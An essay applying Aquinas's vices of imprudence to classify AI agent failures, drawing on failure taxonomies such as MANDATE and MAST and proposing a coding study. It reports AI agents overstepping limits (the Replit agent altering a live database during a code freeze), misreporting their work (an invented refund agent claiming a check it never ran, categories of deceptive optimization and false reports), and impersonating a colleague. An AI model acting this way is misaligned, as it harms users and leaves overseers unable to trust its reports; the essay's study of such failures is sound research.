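Aquinas considers the objection that imprudence can't be a sin, since sins are voluntary and nobody wishes to be imprudent. He answers that the rash man wants the act without wanting the defect, just as a driver can choose to overtake on a blind bend without wishing to be a bad driver.

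If prudence requires what Aquinas thinks it requires, a language model lacks it as a stone lacks sight, so strictly speaking an agent's imprudence is a mere absence. On a looser reading, it could be a privation. The shopping agents that rejected the best product had often bought it on another attempt, so in some sense they could have judged correctly, and their users were entitled to expect it. But a model neither tries to become prudent nor neglects to. Its developers train it, so any negligence in failing to give it better judgment is theirs. Many failures outwardly resemble the contrary act, such as the Replit agent's change to a database during a code freeze. But to commit the act Aquinas has in mind, the agent would have to want to make the change, as the driver wants to overtake.

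A vice is a lasting disposition, so a single act isn't one. Notre Dame's *Treatise on Sin and Vice*, a set of course notes, reports Aquinas's view that a bad act is worse than a bad habit, though the habit lasts longer. Deleting one database would not prove that even a human engineer had a vice. Repeated runs are better evidence, and the web-building agents that usually skipped a required comparison had at least a steady tendency to do so.

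Aquinas uses the same distinction when he says that repentance takes away the sin of an imprudent act but doesn't restore prudence that a person had acquired by practice. Someone who regrets a rash purchase still has to learn to deliberate. An agent's apology changes even less, because writing it doesn't alter the model's trained weights. Unless something else changes, the next run starts with the same tendencies.

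### What the vices presuppose

Aquinas traces each of the four vices to a cause in the person. The last column of the table shows what remains of each vice without that cause.

| Vice | Cause in the person | What is left without the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | An impulse of will or passion, or contempt for a directing rule | Acting without taking counsel in due order |
| Inconsideration | Contempt or neglect of what the judgment depends on | Judging wrongly with the decisive facts at hand |
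| Inconstancy | An appetite for something inordinately pleasing, which reason is too weak to resist | Leaving a good plan with no new reason to leave it |
| Negligence | A remiss will | Leaving undone a due act that one could have done |

In Article 6, Aquinas traces precipitation, inconsideration and inconstancy to lust, leaving out negligence. He argues that prudence, like every intellectual virtue, is perfect when the mind can abstract from what the senses offer, and lust draws the mind toward the senses. Lust can also make the mind waver, and here he quotes the Roman playwright Terence on how love leads to war and then back to peace.

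An agent that manages a database has no body and, as far as anyone can tell, feels no sensual pleasure that could distract it. If the definition of these vices included lust, no agent could have them.

The gravity of a sin also depends on its causes. An act against prudence is a mortal sin, one that destroys charity (the love of God), when it comes from turning away from divine law, as when a man acts precipitately because he despises divine teaching. If he acts without contempt and without harm to anything necessary for salvation, the sin is venial, or lesser. Aquinas applies similar tests to negligence in question 54, article 3 (New Advent text). Negligence is mortal if the omitted act is necessary for salvation, or if the will is so remiss about divine things that it loses charity altogether, which happens chiefly through contempt. It is venial if it comes from a mere lack of fervor and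 concerns something not necessary for salvation.

Developers usually judge an incident's severity by its damage, which neither test measures. A 30-hour outage can be a severe incident, but causing it is perhaps a venial sin if the engineer was tired and acted without contempt. An act of contempt can be grave even if nothing breaks.

### The case for analogy

A word applies by analogy when its uses differ but depend on a central one. Aquinas's usual example is "healthy". An animal is healthy in the full sense, while medicine is called healthy because it produces health, and urine because it is a sign of health. On this view, only a person can be imprudent in the full sense, and an AI agent can be called imprudent only because it resembles or is connected to an imprudent person in some way.

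The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of its departments, treats human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person. It says the word is used functionally in AI, where researchers judge a system by whether it gives appropriate responses, however it produces them. The note also holds that only humans are truly moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences, and that only humans can discern with prudence. If so, an AI agent's failure can hardly be a vice of imprudence.

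The Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Thomist statement, describes human knowing as the act of a living subject ordered to universal truth, an act that computation can't replicate. This is a more serious objection to calling an agent's failure a vice than the agent's lack of passions. If an agent performs no acts of reason, it never takes counsel, so it can't take counsel badly.

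Aquinas answered a medieval version of this question in *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?* (CCEL), an article from an earlier part of the *Summa*. An objector describes a hound that follows a stag to a place where the road splits in three. The hound sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies straight at its target as though it had reason, but the reason is the archer's. He says the same of clocks and all other machines people build. In his view, people call certain animals prudent because God has given them well-ordered inclinations. He thinks these animals clearly don't choose, since all animals of the same nature always act in the same way.

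That last piece of evidence doesn't carry over to agents, since the same model often acts differently when it attempts the same task twice. But much of this variation comes from software picking each piece of the model's text partly at random, and a random pick isn't a choice. Aquinas has a better argument in the same article. He says that the will is drawn to the good in general, so no particular good determines it, and that choice belongs to this kind of power. An agent's trajectory can't show whether the agent has such a power.

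Even the comparison with animals may credit AI agents with too much. *Approaching Other Animals with Caution* notes that for Aquinas, animals are psychological agents in their own right, with powers of perception and appetite. A hungry dog bolts its food because its appetite hurries it. An AI agent has no such appetite, so it belongs with the clocks and engines.

In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) examines the Thomist case in more detail. He first defines virtue thinly, as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in a way that improves the one who has it. An autocorrect program that learns to handle words missing from its dictionary might have a virtue in this sense. By the same standard, a stable disposition to act without evidence could count as a thin vice, though Tabaczek doesn't discuss vices.

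The full definition is much harder to meet. Moral virtue involves the passions, and prudence requires at least an intuitive grasp of human nature and its purpose. People can discover and choose their ultimate end, whereas engineers give an AI system its goals. Tabaczek also holds that intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul, which can't develop from matter alone. He allows that "appetite" in its widest sense, an inclination toward what suits a thing's nature, could apply even to inanimate objects. That might give inconstancy a faint counterpart in an agent, but such an inclination isn't the disordered desire Aquinas describes.

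Tabaczek concludes that AI can't have prudence as Aquinas defines it, but he defends using the phrase "machine prudence" for an analogue of it. His example is a medical system that selects a suitable therapy using data about a patient's past and present and a model of the future. He concedes that classically minded thinkers may object that such phrases blur the line between people and machines, and he suggests new words as an alternative. The Vatican's note raises a similar concern about AI practitioners describing machines in human terms.

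Someone who doesn't believe in an immaterial soul will reject one of Tabaczek's main premises, but his conclusion that AI systems can't be virtuous is fairly safe without it. He reports that Constantinescu and Crisp, working from Aristotle's ethics, also denied that AI systems can be virtuous while allowing that they can behave virtuously. An agent could likewise behave imprudently without being imprudent. Even a reader with no opinion about souls has no good evidence that an agent failed because its will was remiss or its passions were too strong.

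### Classes without causes

The best defense of the four classes is that Aquinas defines them by which act of reason fails. He makes this division in article 2 and doesn't bring in lust until article 6, after he has defined the vices that arise from it. He says there that they arise "chiefly" from lust, and he accepts that envy and anger can also cause inconstancy. A person could therefore be inconstant without lust, so lust can't be part of what inconstancy is.

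Aquinas also uses moral words in senses that carry no blame. According to CCEL's text of question 21 in the first half of the second part, "although there be sin in natural actions, there is no blame", because a natural agent does not control its actions. "Sin" here means only a failure to reach the proper end. In question 71, *Of Vice And Sin Considered In Themselves*, he says that a thing has a vice when it is not disposed as befits its nature, and he quotes Augustine, who called any lack of natural perfection a vice. Marine insurers still use the word in roughly this way when they call fruit's tendency to rot an "inherent vice".

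An agent is an artifact, so it has no nature in Aquinas's sense, but it has a purpose that people gave it. An agent built to issue refunds is badly disposed for that purpose if it regularly skips the records it needs. That bad disposition is a vice in a wide sense, whether or not the agent deserves blame.

The Lyceum Institute also objects that there are no acts of reason here to fail, but "counsel" can name a function in the agent's work instead of an act of a mind. A clock can run slow or stop without knowing the time, and the two faults need different repairs. Similarly, looking up a table's column names does for a database query part of what counsel does for a human decision, whether or not the agent understands any of it. A developer can find that this step was missing without deciding whether the agent thinks.

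Dropping the causes weakens the scheme at one point. Aquinas distinguishes inconstancy from negligence by cause, whereas the table relies on whether the record shows that the agent left a plan or never carried out part of it. An agent that writes a test, edits the code and submits without running the test could be classed as either. A careful reader might prefer a single class for failures of command, which would leave three classes for three acts. Dropping the causes affects precipitation and inconsideration less, although a reader still has to separate neglect from inability.

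Aquinas's judgments about blame and the gravity of a sin don't apply to agents, because they depend on contempt, fervor and charity. This seems an acceptable loss for a classification meant to guide repairs. The greater danger is that the labels may mislead people. If a company's incident report calls the agent negligent, readers may stop asking who gave it access to live data.

### The people who build and deploy agents

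If a clock's regular motion shows its maker's reason, a fault in the clock may show a defect in that reason. This inference is weaker for AI agents because developers train a model without specifying each response, whereas a clockmaker chooses every gear. An agent can therefore fail even though everyone involved took due care. The four vices still apply literally to the people involved, because they have wills, passions and duties.

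In its note, the Vatican calls for accountability at each stage where people use AI to make decisions, and it holds users responsible for the power they delegate. When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on AI in May 2026, he said that decisions about technology must never be separated from conscience and responsibility, and quoted Saint Paul's call to "keep awake" (Holy See Press Office, 2026). Aquinas explains solicitude in terms of a similar watchfulness.

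The deletion of July 2025 involved a documented omission by the agent's developer, Replit. Within days, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said that Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an application couldn't alter its live data. The company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. Jason Lemkin had neither safeguard when he declared his code freeze, so the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent.

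Replit's failure to separate its development and live databases looks like a lack of prudence that people could and should have had. Replit could have separated them, since it began doing so within days of the accident. It arguably should have, because keeping live data away from development work was already common practice among software teams. If the danger had been impossible to foresee, the omission would have been simple ignorance.

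Any of the four vices could explain it. If nobody at Replit asked before the launch what the agent could reach, that was precipitation. If the staff knew that the agent could change live data and decided that written instructions would restrain it, they were inconsiderate. They were inconstant if they had planned to separate the databases but gave up the plan to launch earlier, and negligent if they always meant to separate them but never did. Masad's post doesn't show which vice it was. Design documents, task lists and the memories of the people involved might, whereas an agent's trajectory can't be expected to show which vice explains the agent's failure. The answer could also differ between employees, since a company doesn't have a single will.

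An omission does not have to be deliberate to count against someone. The Jacques Maritain Center's *Elements of Moral Theology* gives the example of a man who chooses to sit up late and so misses the morning service. He never decided to miss it, but the omission follows from that choice. In the same way, a manager who assigns every engineer to new features may leave a safeguard unbuilt.

Lust is unlikely to explain such choices. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) reports that Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and spoke at the encyclical's presentation, named ambition, competition and financial pressure among the incentives that influence developers. Any of these could be the inordinate attraction behind inconstancy. If a company conceals a known danger to protect its sales, its fault belongs with guile and fraud.

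Lemkin's share of the blame depends on what he could have known. If he had reason to think the code freeze would hold, he was mistaken but not imprudent. If he had already seen the agent ignore his instructions and still relied on another, he neglected evidence he needed to judge well.

Replit's omission would be graver if someone had dismissed a warning out of contempt, but nothing in Masad's post suggests that. The successful rollback reduced the harm to Lemkin but not Replit's fault, since the safeguard was missing before the agent deleted anything. A company that gave its agents the same access without the safeguard would have made the same omission, even if it was lucky and had no accident.

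## Sorting reported agent failures by the four vices

The four vices can describe an agent's failure without assigning blame. Readers need a written procedure to sort failures consistently. The obvious one is to check counsel first, then judgment, then command, following Aquinas's order for the acts of prudence.

### Coding a trajectory by its earliest failure

Before choosing a vice, the coder (the person who assigns the label) has to check that the agent caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports cases where it did not, from a public collection of failed runs called Who&When. The collection includes 58 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under a lead agent. In 26 of those, the model provider's content filter shut down the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The coder should also set aside tasks that the agent had no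 means or ability to complete.

Next, the coder finds the earliest failure, the first step that went wrong in a way that led to the final result. This can differ from the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have saved the run. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, the earliest fault that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* identified came before the step that human annotators marked as decisive. Coders need to know which to look for, since coding the later step would probably lead them to classify some cases of precipitation as inconsideration.

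The coder then asks four questions about the earliest failure and stops at the first one that identifies a fault.

1. Did the agent look for the information it needed? If it could have found the information but never tried, the failure is precipitation.
2. Did it weigh what it had? If it decided as though a decisive fact, or a known gap, didn't matter, the failure is inconsideration.
3. Did it drop a right conclusion? If it had settled on the right course and didn't carry it out, with no new fact to justify the change, the failure is one of command.
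4. Did anything visible pull it away? If another action or goal took the place of the right one, the failure of command is inconstancy. If nothing did, it is negligence.

The coder also needs two other labels: "outside the scheme", for failures such as deception and over-persistence, and "cannot tell".

### An invented example

The following trajectory is invented. A concert hall asks its agent to refund everyone who bought a ticket for a cancelled show.

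| Step | What the trajectory records |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the request, which tells it to confirm the refunds in the payment log |
| 2 | It reads the hall's policy, under which resellers refund their own customers |
| 3 | It downloads 212 orders, 14 of which came through resellers |
| 4 | It writes that it will refund the other 198 one at a time and then check the log |
| 5 | It reads a help page about a command that refunds every order for an event |
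| 6 | It writes that this command is faster, and runs it |
| 7 | It reports that it has confirmed all the refunds in the log, which it never opened |

The agent first fails at step 6, when it refunds 14 orders it should have left alone. Its counsel was adequate, because it had looked up the policy, the orders and the command. At step 4 it had weighed the policy and reached the right conclusion. It then dropped that conclusion after learning only that a faster command existed, which did not justify refunding the wrong people. The label is inconstancy because the faster command is a visible rival.

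Another coder could reasonably call this inconsideration, because the agent may still have meant to exclude the resellers and not noticed that "every order" included them. The trajectory fits both accounts. Under a tie-break rule, coders could treat a right conclusion as dropped whenever the agent has stated it and nothing later counts against it. Coders would then agree more often, but they wouldn't be better at finding out what happened.

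Step 7 contains two more failures. The agent skipped a check it had planned, which is negligence because nothing in the record drew it away from the check. It also gave a false report, which falls outside the scheme. The coder should give both failures secondary labels, because the main label covers neither.

The main label can also leave out most of what went wrong in a real run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Its earliest failure was arguably precipitation, since it never looked for Turner. But most of the run was idle waiting, which none of the four vices covers.

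### Mapping MANDATE

*Babysitting AI Agents* has the largest set of reported failures to try the scheme on. The paper collects 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, and uses them to build MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 failure categories in seven groups. A language model then found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, with 6,623 instances in total.

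Posts are users' accounts, so a coder can't answer the four questions from them as they could from a trajectory. They can only check whether each category's definition fits a single vice. The counts in the table come from *Babysitting AI Agents*. The mapping to Aquinas is new to this table, and no second reader has checked it.

| MANDATE category | Instances | Place in Aquinas's scheme (original mapping) |
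|---|---|---|
| **Clear place** | **1,610** | |
| Execution deviation | 763 | Inconstancy: leaves a plan that the user had accepted |
| Premature termination | 301 | Negligence: stops before the work is done |
| Under-escalation | 276 | Precipitation: takes a serious step without asking |
| Confidence miscalibration | 237 | Inconsideration: claims more certainty than the evidence supports |
| Self-evaluation bias | 33 | Inconsideration: rates its own work too highly |
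| **Disputed** | **2,551** | |
| Instruction violation | 863 | Any of the four |
| Resource inefficiency | 603 | Inconsideration, or doing too much |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 498 | Precipitation, inconstancy, or doing too much |
| Exposure of information | 163 | Inconsideration, or a fault in the harness |
| Planning failure | 117 | Precipitation or inconsideration |
| Agreement bias | 90 | Inconsideration, or inconstancy if it gives up a correct view to please the user |
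| Security circumvention | 88 | Precipitation through contempt of a rule, or craftiness |
| Role boundary violation | 52 | Precipitation, inconsideration or inconstancy |
| Unsanctioned delegation | 42 | Inconsideration, or doing too much |
| Environment adaptation failure | 35 | Inconsideration or pertinacity |
| **No place** | **2,462** | |
| Unbounded or idle execution | 1,017 | Over-persistence |
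| Execution misrepresentation | 679 | False report about what the agent did |
| Environment misrepresentation | 213 | False report about files or services |
| Tooling misrepresentation | 204 | False report about the agent's tools |
| Deceptive optimization | 127 | Fraud |
| Over-positivity toward the user | 89 | A fault of manner |
| Over-escalation | 81 | Excess caution |
| Reference misrepresentation | 52 | False report about a source |

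On this first pass, 24% of the instances have a clear place, 39% are disputed and 37% have no place. The 24% is a high estimate because almost half of those instances are execution deviation, whose definition also covers skipping expected steps, such as reviewing a fix before applying it, which could be negligence. Without execution deviation, the clear share falls to 847 instances, or 13%. Execution deviation would have a clear place again if inconstancy and negligence were a single class for failures of command.

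Whether a failure counts as "disputed" or "no place" depends heavily on the reader's judgment. The table puts all 1,148 false reports outside the scheme, but some may be honest mistakes by an agent that failed to check (precipitation) or misread what it found (inconsideration). Treating all the false reports as disputed cuts the "no place" share to 20% and raises the disputed share to 56%. Some idle running might also be inconsideration, if the agent ignored signs that it was stuck. Treating all idle running as disputed too leaves 4% with no place and 71% disputed.

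The most secure result is therefore that at most about a quarter of the instances clearly fit one vice. The disputed cases may be less of a problem than they look, because MANDATE divides failures by what the user experienced and the vices divide them by what went wrong in the agent's work, so one MANDATE category can contain several vices. For example, an agent may break an instruction because it never looked it up, misapplied it, or followed it for a while and then dropped it. A coder who had the trajectories might be able to sort some of these failures by vice.

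### Why the shares are not prevalence

These percentages don't show how often agents fail in each way, because people are more likely to post about a failure that annoyed them or cost them money. The communities also focus heavily on programming, and one of them, r/ClaudeAI, supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 posts that described a failure.

The classifier also introduces errors. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms. Averaged across categories, 95% of its labels on a test sample were correct, but it found only 66% of the failures. That share ranged from 62% to 100% by category, so some categories are more undercounted than others.

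The count also depends on how a failure is defined. *Babysitting AI Agents* excluded cases where the model was not good enough at the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. A user who sees only a wrong answer may not know that the agent had the right facts and neglected them, so many cases of inconsideration could have been mistaken for lack of skill and excluded.

The researchers checked the posts against experience by showing 73 frequent users short scenarios and asking whether the same thing had happened to them. Each category had 14 to 17 raters. The categories' ranking by number of reports was almost unrelated to their ranking by experience (Spearman's ρ = 0.031, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Agreement bias made up 1.4% of the Reddit instances, but 15 of 17 raters had experienced it. Idle running made up 15.4%, and 11 of 17 had experienced it.

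Over the 18 months, the group of categories that includes execution deviation and instruction violation fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reports, while complaints about stopping and wasted resources rose. So the same mapping could give quite different shares for posts from a different year.

### Comparison with MAST

Cemri and colleagues (2025) presented MAST, one of the best-known taxonomies of agent failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They built it from 150 traces of multi-agent systems, then used it to annotate more than 1,600 traces from seven such systems. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), the groups cover faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents and poor checking of results, and MAST also classifies each mode by whether it tends to arise before, during or after the main work.

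The table sorts the 14 modes by the same test as before, and this mapping is also original.

| MAST group | Modes that mostly fit one vice | Modes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | None | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failing to ask for clarification (precipitation), ignoring another agent's input (inconsideration), task derailment (inconstancy) | Conversation reset, withholding information, mismatch between reasoning and action |
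| Task verification | Premature termination (negligence), missing or incomplete verification (negligence), incorrect verification (inconsideration) | None |

Six of the 14 modes mostly fit one vice. A seventh, the mismatch between reasoning and action, is closest to Aquinas's idea that someone can judge rightly and fail to act on it. It is a failure of command, though we can't tell from its name which vice it involves. MAST puts it among the breakdowns between agents, but an agent working alone can fail this way too.

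MAST's groups help a developer decide whether to look at the system's design, the messages between agents or the final checks, but they don't separate failures of counsel from failures of judgment. Jha, Arora and colleagues needed that distinction in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer networks. They used MAST for problems such as abandoned plans and repeated tool calls. For the diagnosis itself, they recorded whether the agent ever saw the faulty component, queried it, named it as a cause and included it in the final answer. These stages roughly follow the order of Aquinas's acts.

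In these runs, the agents often failed because they never fetched the decisive evidence, and they seldom ignored evidence they had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* seems to find the opposite, since its agents rarely acted on the evidence against their errors. The two results may be compatible, because Jha and colleagues looked for evidence that would support the right diagnosis, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counted anything that contradicted the wrong belief. An agent can have reason to doubt its answer without having the evidence it needs to find a better one. A coding manual therefore has to define "needed information", or one coder will classify a failure as precipitation and another will classify the same failure as inconsideration. The natural definition is the information that would have been enough to make the right decision.

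Mapping one taxonomy onto another usually leaves gaps, even when both are modern. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. It found 20 failure modes and compared each with MAST. Five occur in both taxonomies, six are more acute versions of a MAST mode, and two change their meaning when the agents work for different parties. The remaining seven have no counterpart in MAST, and three MAST modes have none in the new taxonomy.

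By the same measure, eight of MANDATE's 23 categories, also 35%, fit none of the four vices. So the scheme's gaps are not unusually large for a taxonomy used outside its original setting. Its ten disputed categories are a greater weakness.

### Overlap and agreement

A taxonomy should also put each failure in only one category, but few do. In MANDATE, about 35% of the posts that described a failure fell into two or more categories. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring teams of agents, links hallucination to at least three MAST modes.

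The earliest-failure rule requires a single choice, which can be hard to make. *DoVer* (2025) examines runs in which agents abandon one approach and try another, making different mistakes in each attempt. In one attempt, the lead agent gave an invalid instruction and the web-browsing agent made things worse by doing something unrelated. A coder has to decide which attempts contributed to the final failure before asking which act of reason went wrong.

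It is unknown how far coders would agree about the four vices, but similar tasks give some idea. In *TrajAudit* (2026), two annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in runs by coding agents and agreed on the step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause in 1,496 failed trajectories. All three picked the same step in 51% of them, and two of the three agreed in another 23%. The researchers reviewed the remaining 26% by hand.

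Annotators must agree on the kind of failure as well as the step. On the kind, the annotators for *Babysitting AI Agents* reached an average kappa of 0.71, and those for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reached 0.88. Language models may agree less. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that models could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even with the same input and definitions.

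Coders who sort failures by vice have to agree on both the step and the vice. If they chose the same step 80% of the time, and the same vice in 80% of those cases, they would agree on both only 64% of the time. Inconstancy and negligence would probably be the hardest vices to tell apart.

### Choosing a remedy

The best practical argument for the scheme is that each vice suggests a different repair: for precipitation, a required look-up; for inconsideration, a review of the plan; for inconstancy, reminders of the plan; and for negligence, a check before the agent stops.

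The kind of failure affects which repairs can work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined whether the harness could have rescued 95 failed runs by restoring the agent to its state just before the first fault. This would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In Jha and colleagues' study, the main problem was evidence that agents never fetched, so they had an ordinary program decide where to look next and used the model only to interpret what the program found. This raised their measure of consistent accuracy sevenfold on average.

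A developer who knows which act failed still may not know which component to change. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests, an agent had to look up the winner of a football match. The harness had blocked its built-in browsing tool, and the agent told the others that it had no access to the web. It could have reached the web with an ordinary command but never tried. This is precipitation by the four questions, which suggests making the agent investigate further. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest changing the harness instead, and making the agent's tools match its real permissions does seem simpler. Their taxonomy lists a likely place to repair each failure mode, such as the model, the harness or the rules for exchanging messages. A classification by the four vices would need a similar second label.

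Users already match some remedies to failures without using Aquinas's categories. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority, and to check its work by hand after it misreported something. But changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of those they proposed. If better instructions fixed most failures whatever their cause, developers would gain little from distinguishing the four vices.

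### What reasoning text can't settle

A coder often relies on the agent's reasoning text to decide whether it reached a right conclusion and dropped it. This can be misleading, as in Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal tasks, where the lead agent in many runs never contacted other agents who held documents it needed. One lead agent, running in Claude Code, wrote that "the listed agents are peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". Lead agents running in OpenAI's Codex sent no messages in 46 runs and didn't mention the other agents in any of them.

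Under the four questions, the Claude agent's failure is inconsideration, because it considered its colleagues but misjudged their relevance. The Codex agents' failure is precipitation, because they apparently never thought of asking. But all of the agents left out the same step, and they may differ only in how much they write down. A developer who compared the two systems by counting vices could mistake a difference in writing habits for a difference in reasoning.

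Text that states a right conclusion can also mislead. In the invented example, the agent wrote that it would leave out the resellers' orders. If that sentence never guided its later steps, the agent never reached a conclusion that it could later drop.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind on judging whether an AI system has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave exactly the same record but the system drifted in only one of them, anyone who judges by the record alone must give both runs the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same record. The paper's everyday example is a bibliography entry, which can look complete whether or not the cited work exists, so one has to search for the work to find out.

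The same argument applies to the four vices. The fact about resellers might influence the model's computation in one run but be outweighed, and have no influence in another. If both runs produce the same text, no coder can tell them apart. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means coders could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which act failed.

Better evidence has to come from outside the record. Researchers can resume a run just before the failure, change one thing and see whether the agent now succeeds. For *TrajAudit*, annotators wrote a corrected version of the step they had blamed, and the agent continued from there. A success suggests that the step contributed to the failure but doesn't prove that it was the only cause.

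### A study that could settle reliability

A study of the four vices should begin with about 300 failed trajectories from several kinds of task, such as programming, shopping and customer service. The researchers would need each environment's logs as well as the agent's messages, so that coders could check what information was available. They would also have to look for extra cases of the rarer vices, because if only 5% of the failures were inconstancy, the sample would contain about 15 examples.

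Three coders would practise on 60 of the trajectories, discuss their disagreements and revise the manual. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models give wrong answers, shows the value of this stage. Its two annotators agreed on 71.4% of one early set of 21 cases, and after discussion their overall agreement on the same kind of label reached 88.2%. The three coders would then label the remaining 240 trajectories independently.

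Researchers should measure annotators' disagreements before the annotators settle them. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators marked the labels they were unsure about and discussed them until everyone agreed. This is a sensible way to produce a clean data set, but agreement after discussion doesn't show that readers working separately would have chosen the same labels.

The researchers would calculate kappa for each pair of coders:

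κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agreed on 75% of the trajectories and would have agreed on 25% by chance, kappa would be 0.67. The margin of error would be about 0.07 either way with 240 trajectories, but about 0.25 with 21, which is too wide to distinguish a good scheme from a mediocre one. The researchers should choose a passing score in advance. A kappa of 0.7 would be reasonable, since it is close to what MANDATE achieved.

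Some variations would show where disagreements come from:

- For half of the trajectories, the researchers mark the failed step, so that coders only have to choose the class.
- A separate group of coders works without the reasoning text. If their labels differ greatly from the first group's, the scheme depends on how much an agent writes.
- The researchers recalculate kappa with inconstancy and negligence merged. A large rise would favour three classes over four.
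- Another group uses MAST, or plain labels such as "didn't look" and "didn't finish". If the plain labels work as well, Aquinas's terms add little to the sorting.

A final experiment would test whether the labels help anyone choose a repair. The researchers would resume a sample of the runs just before the failed step and try each of the four remedies several times on every run. They would also resume each run unchanged, since some would succeed by luck. If a required look-up fixed mostly the runs that coders had labelled precipitate, and reminders fixed mostly the inconstant ones, the labels would help in choosing repairs. If one remedy worked best whatever the label, developers could use it without sorting the failures first, even if the coders had agreed on the labels.
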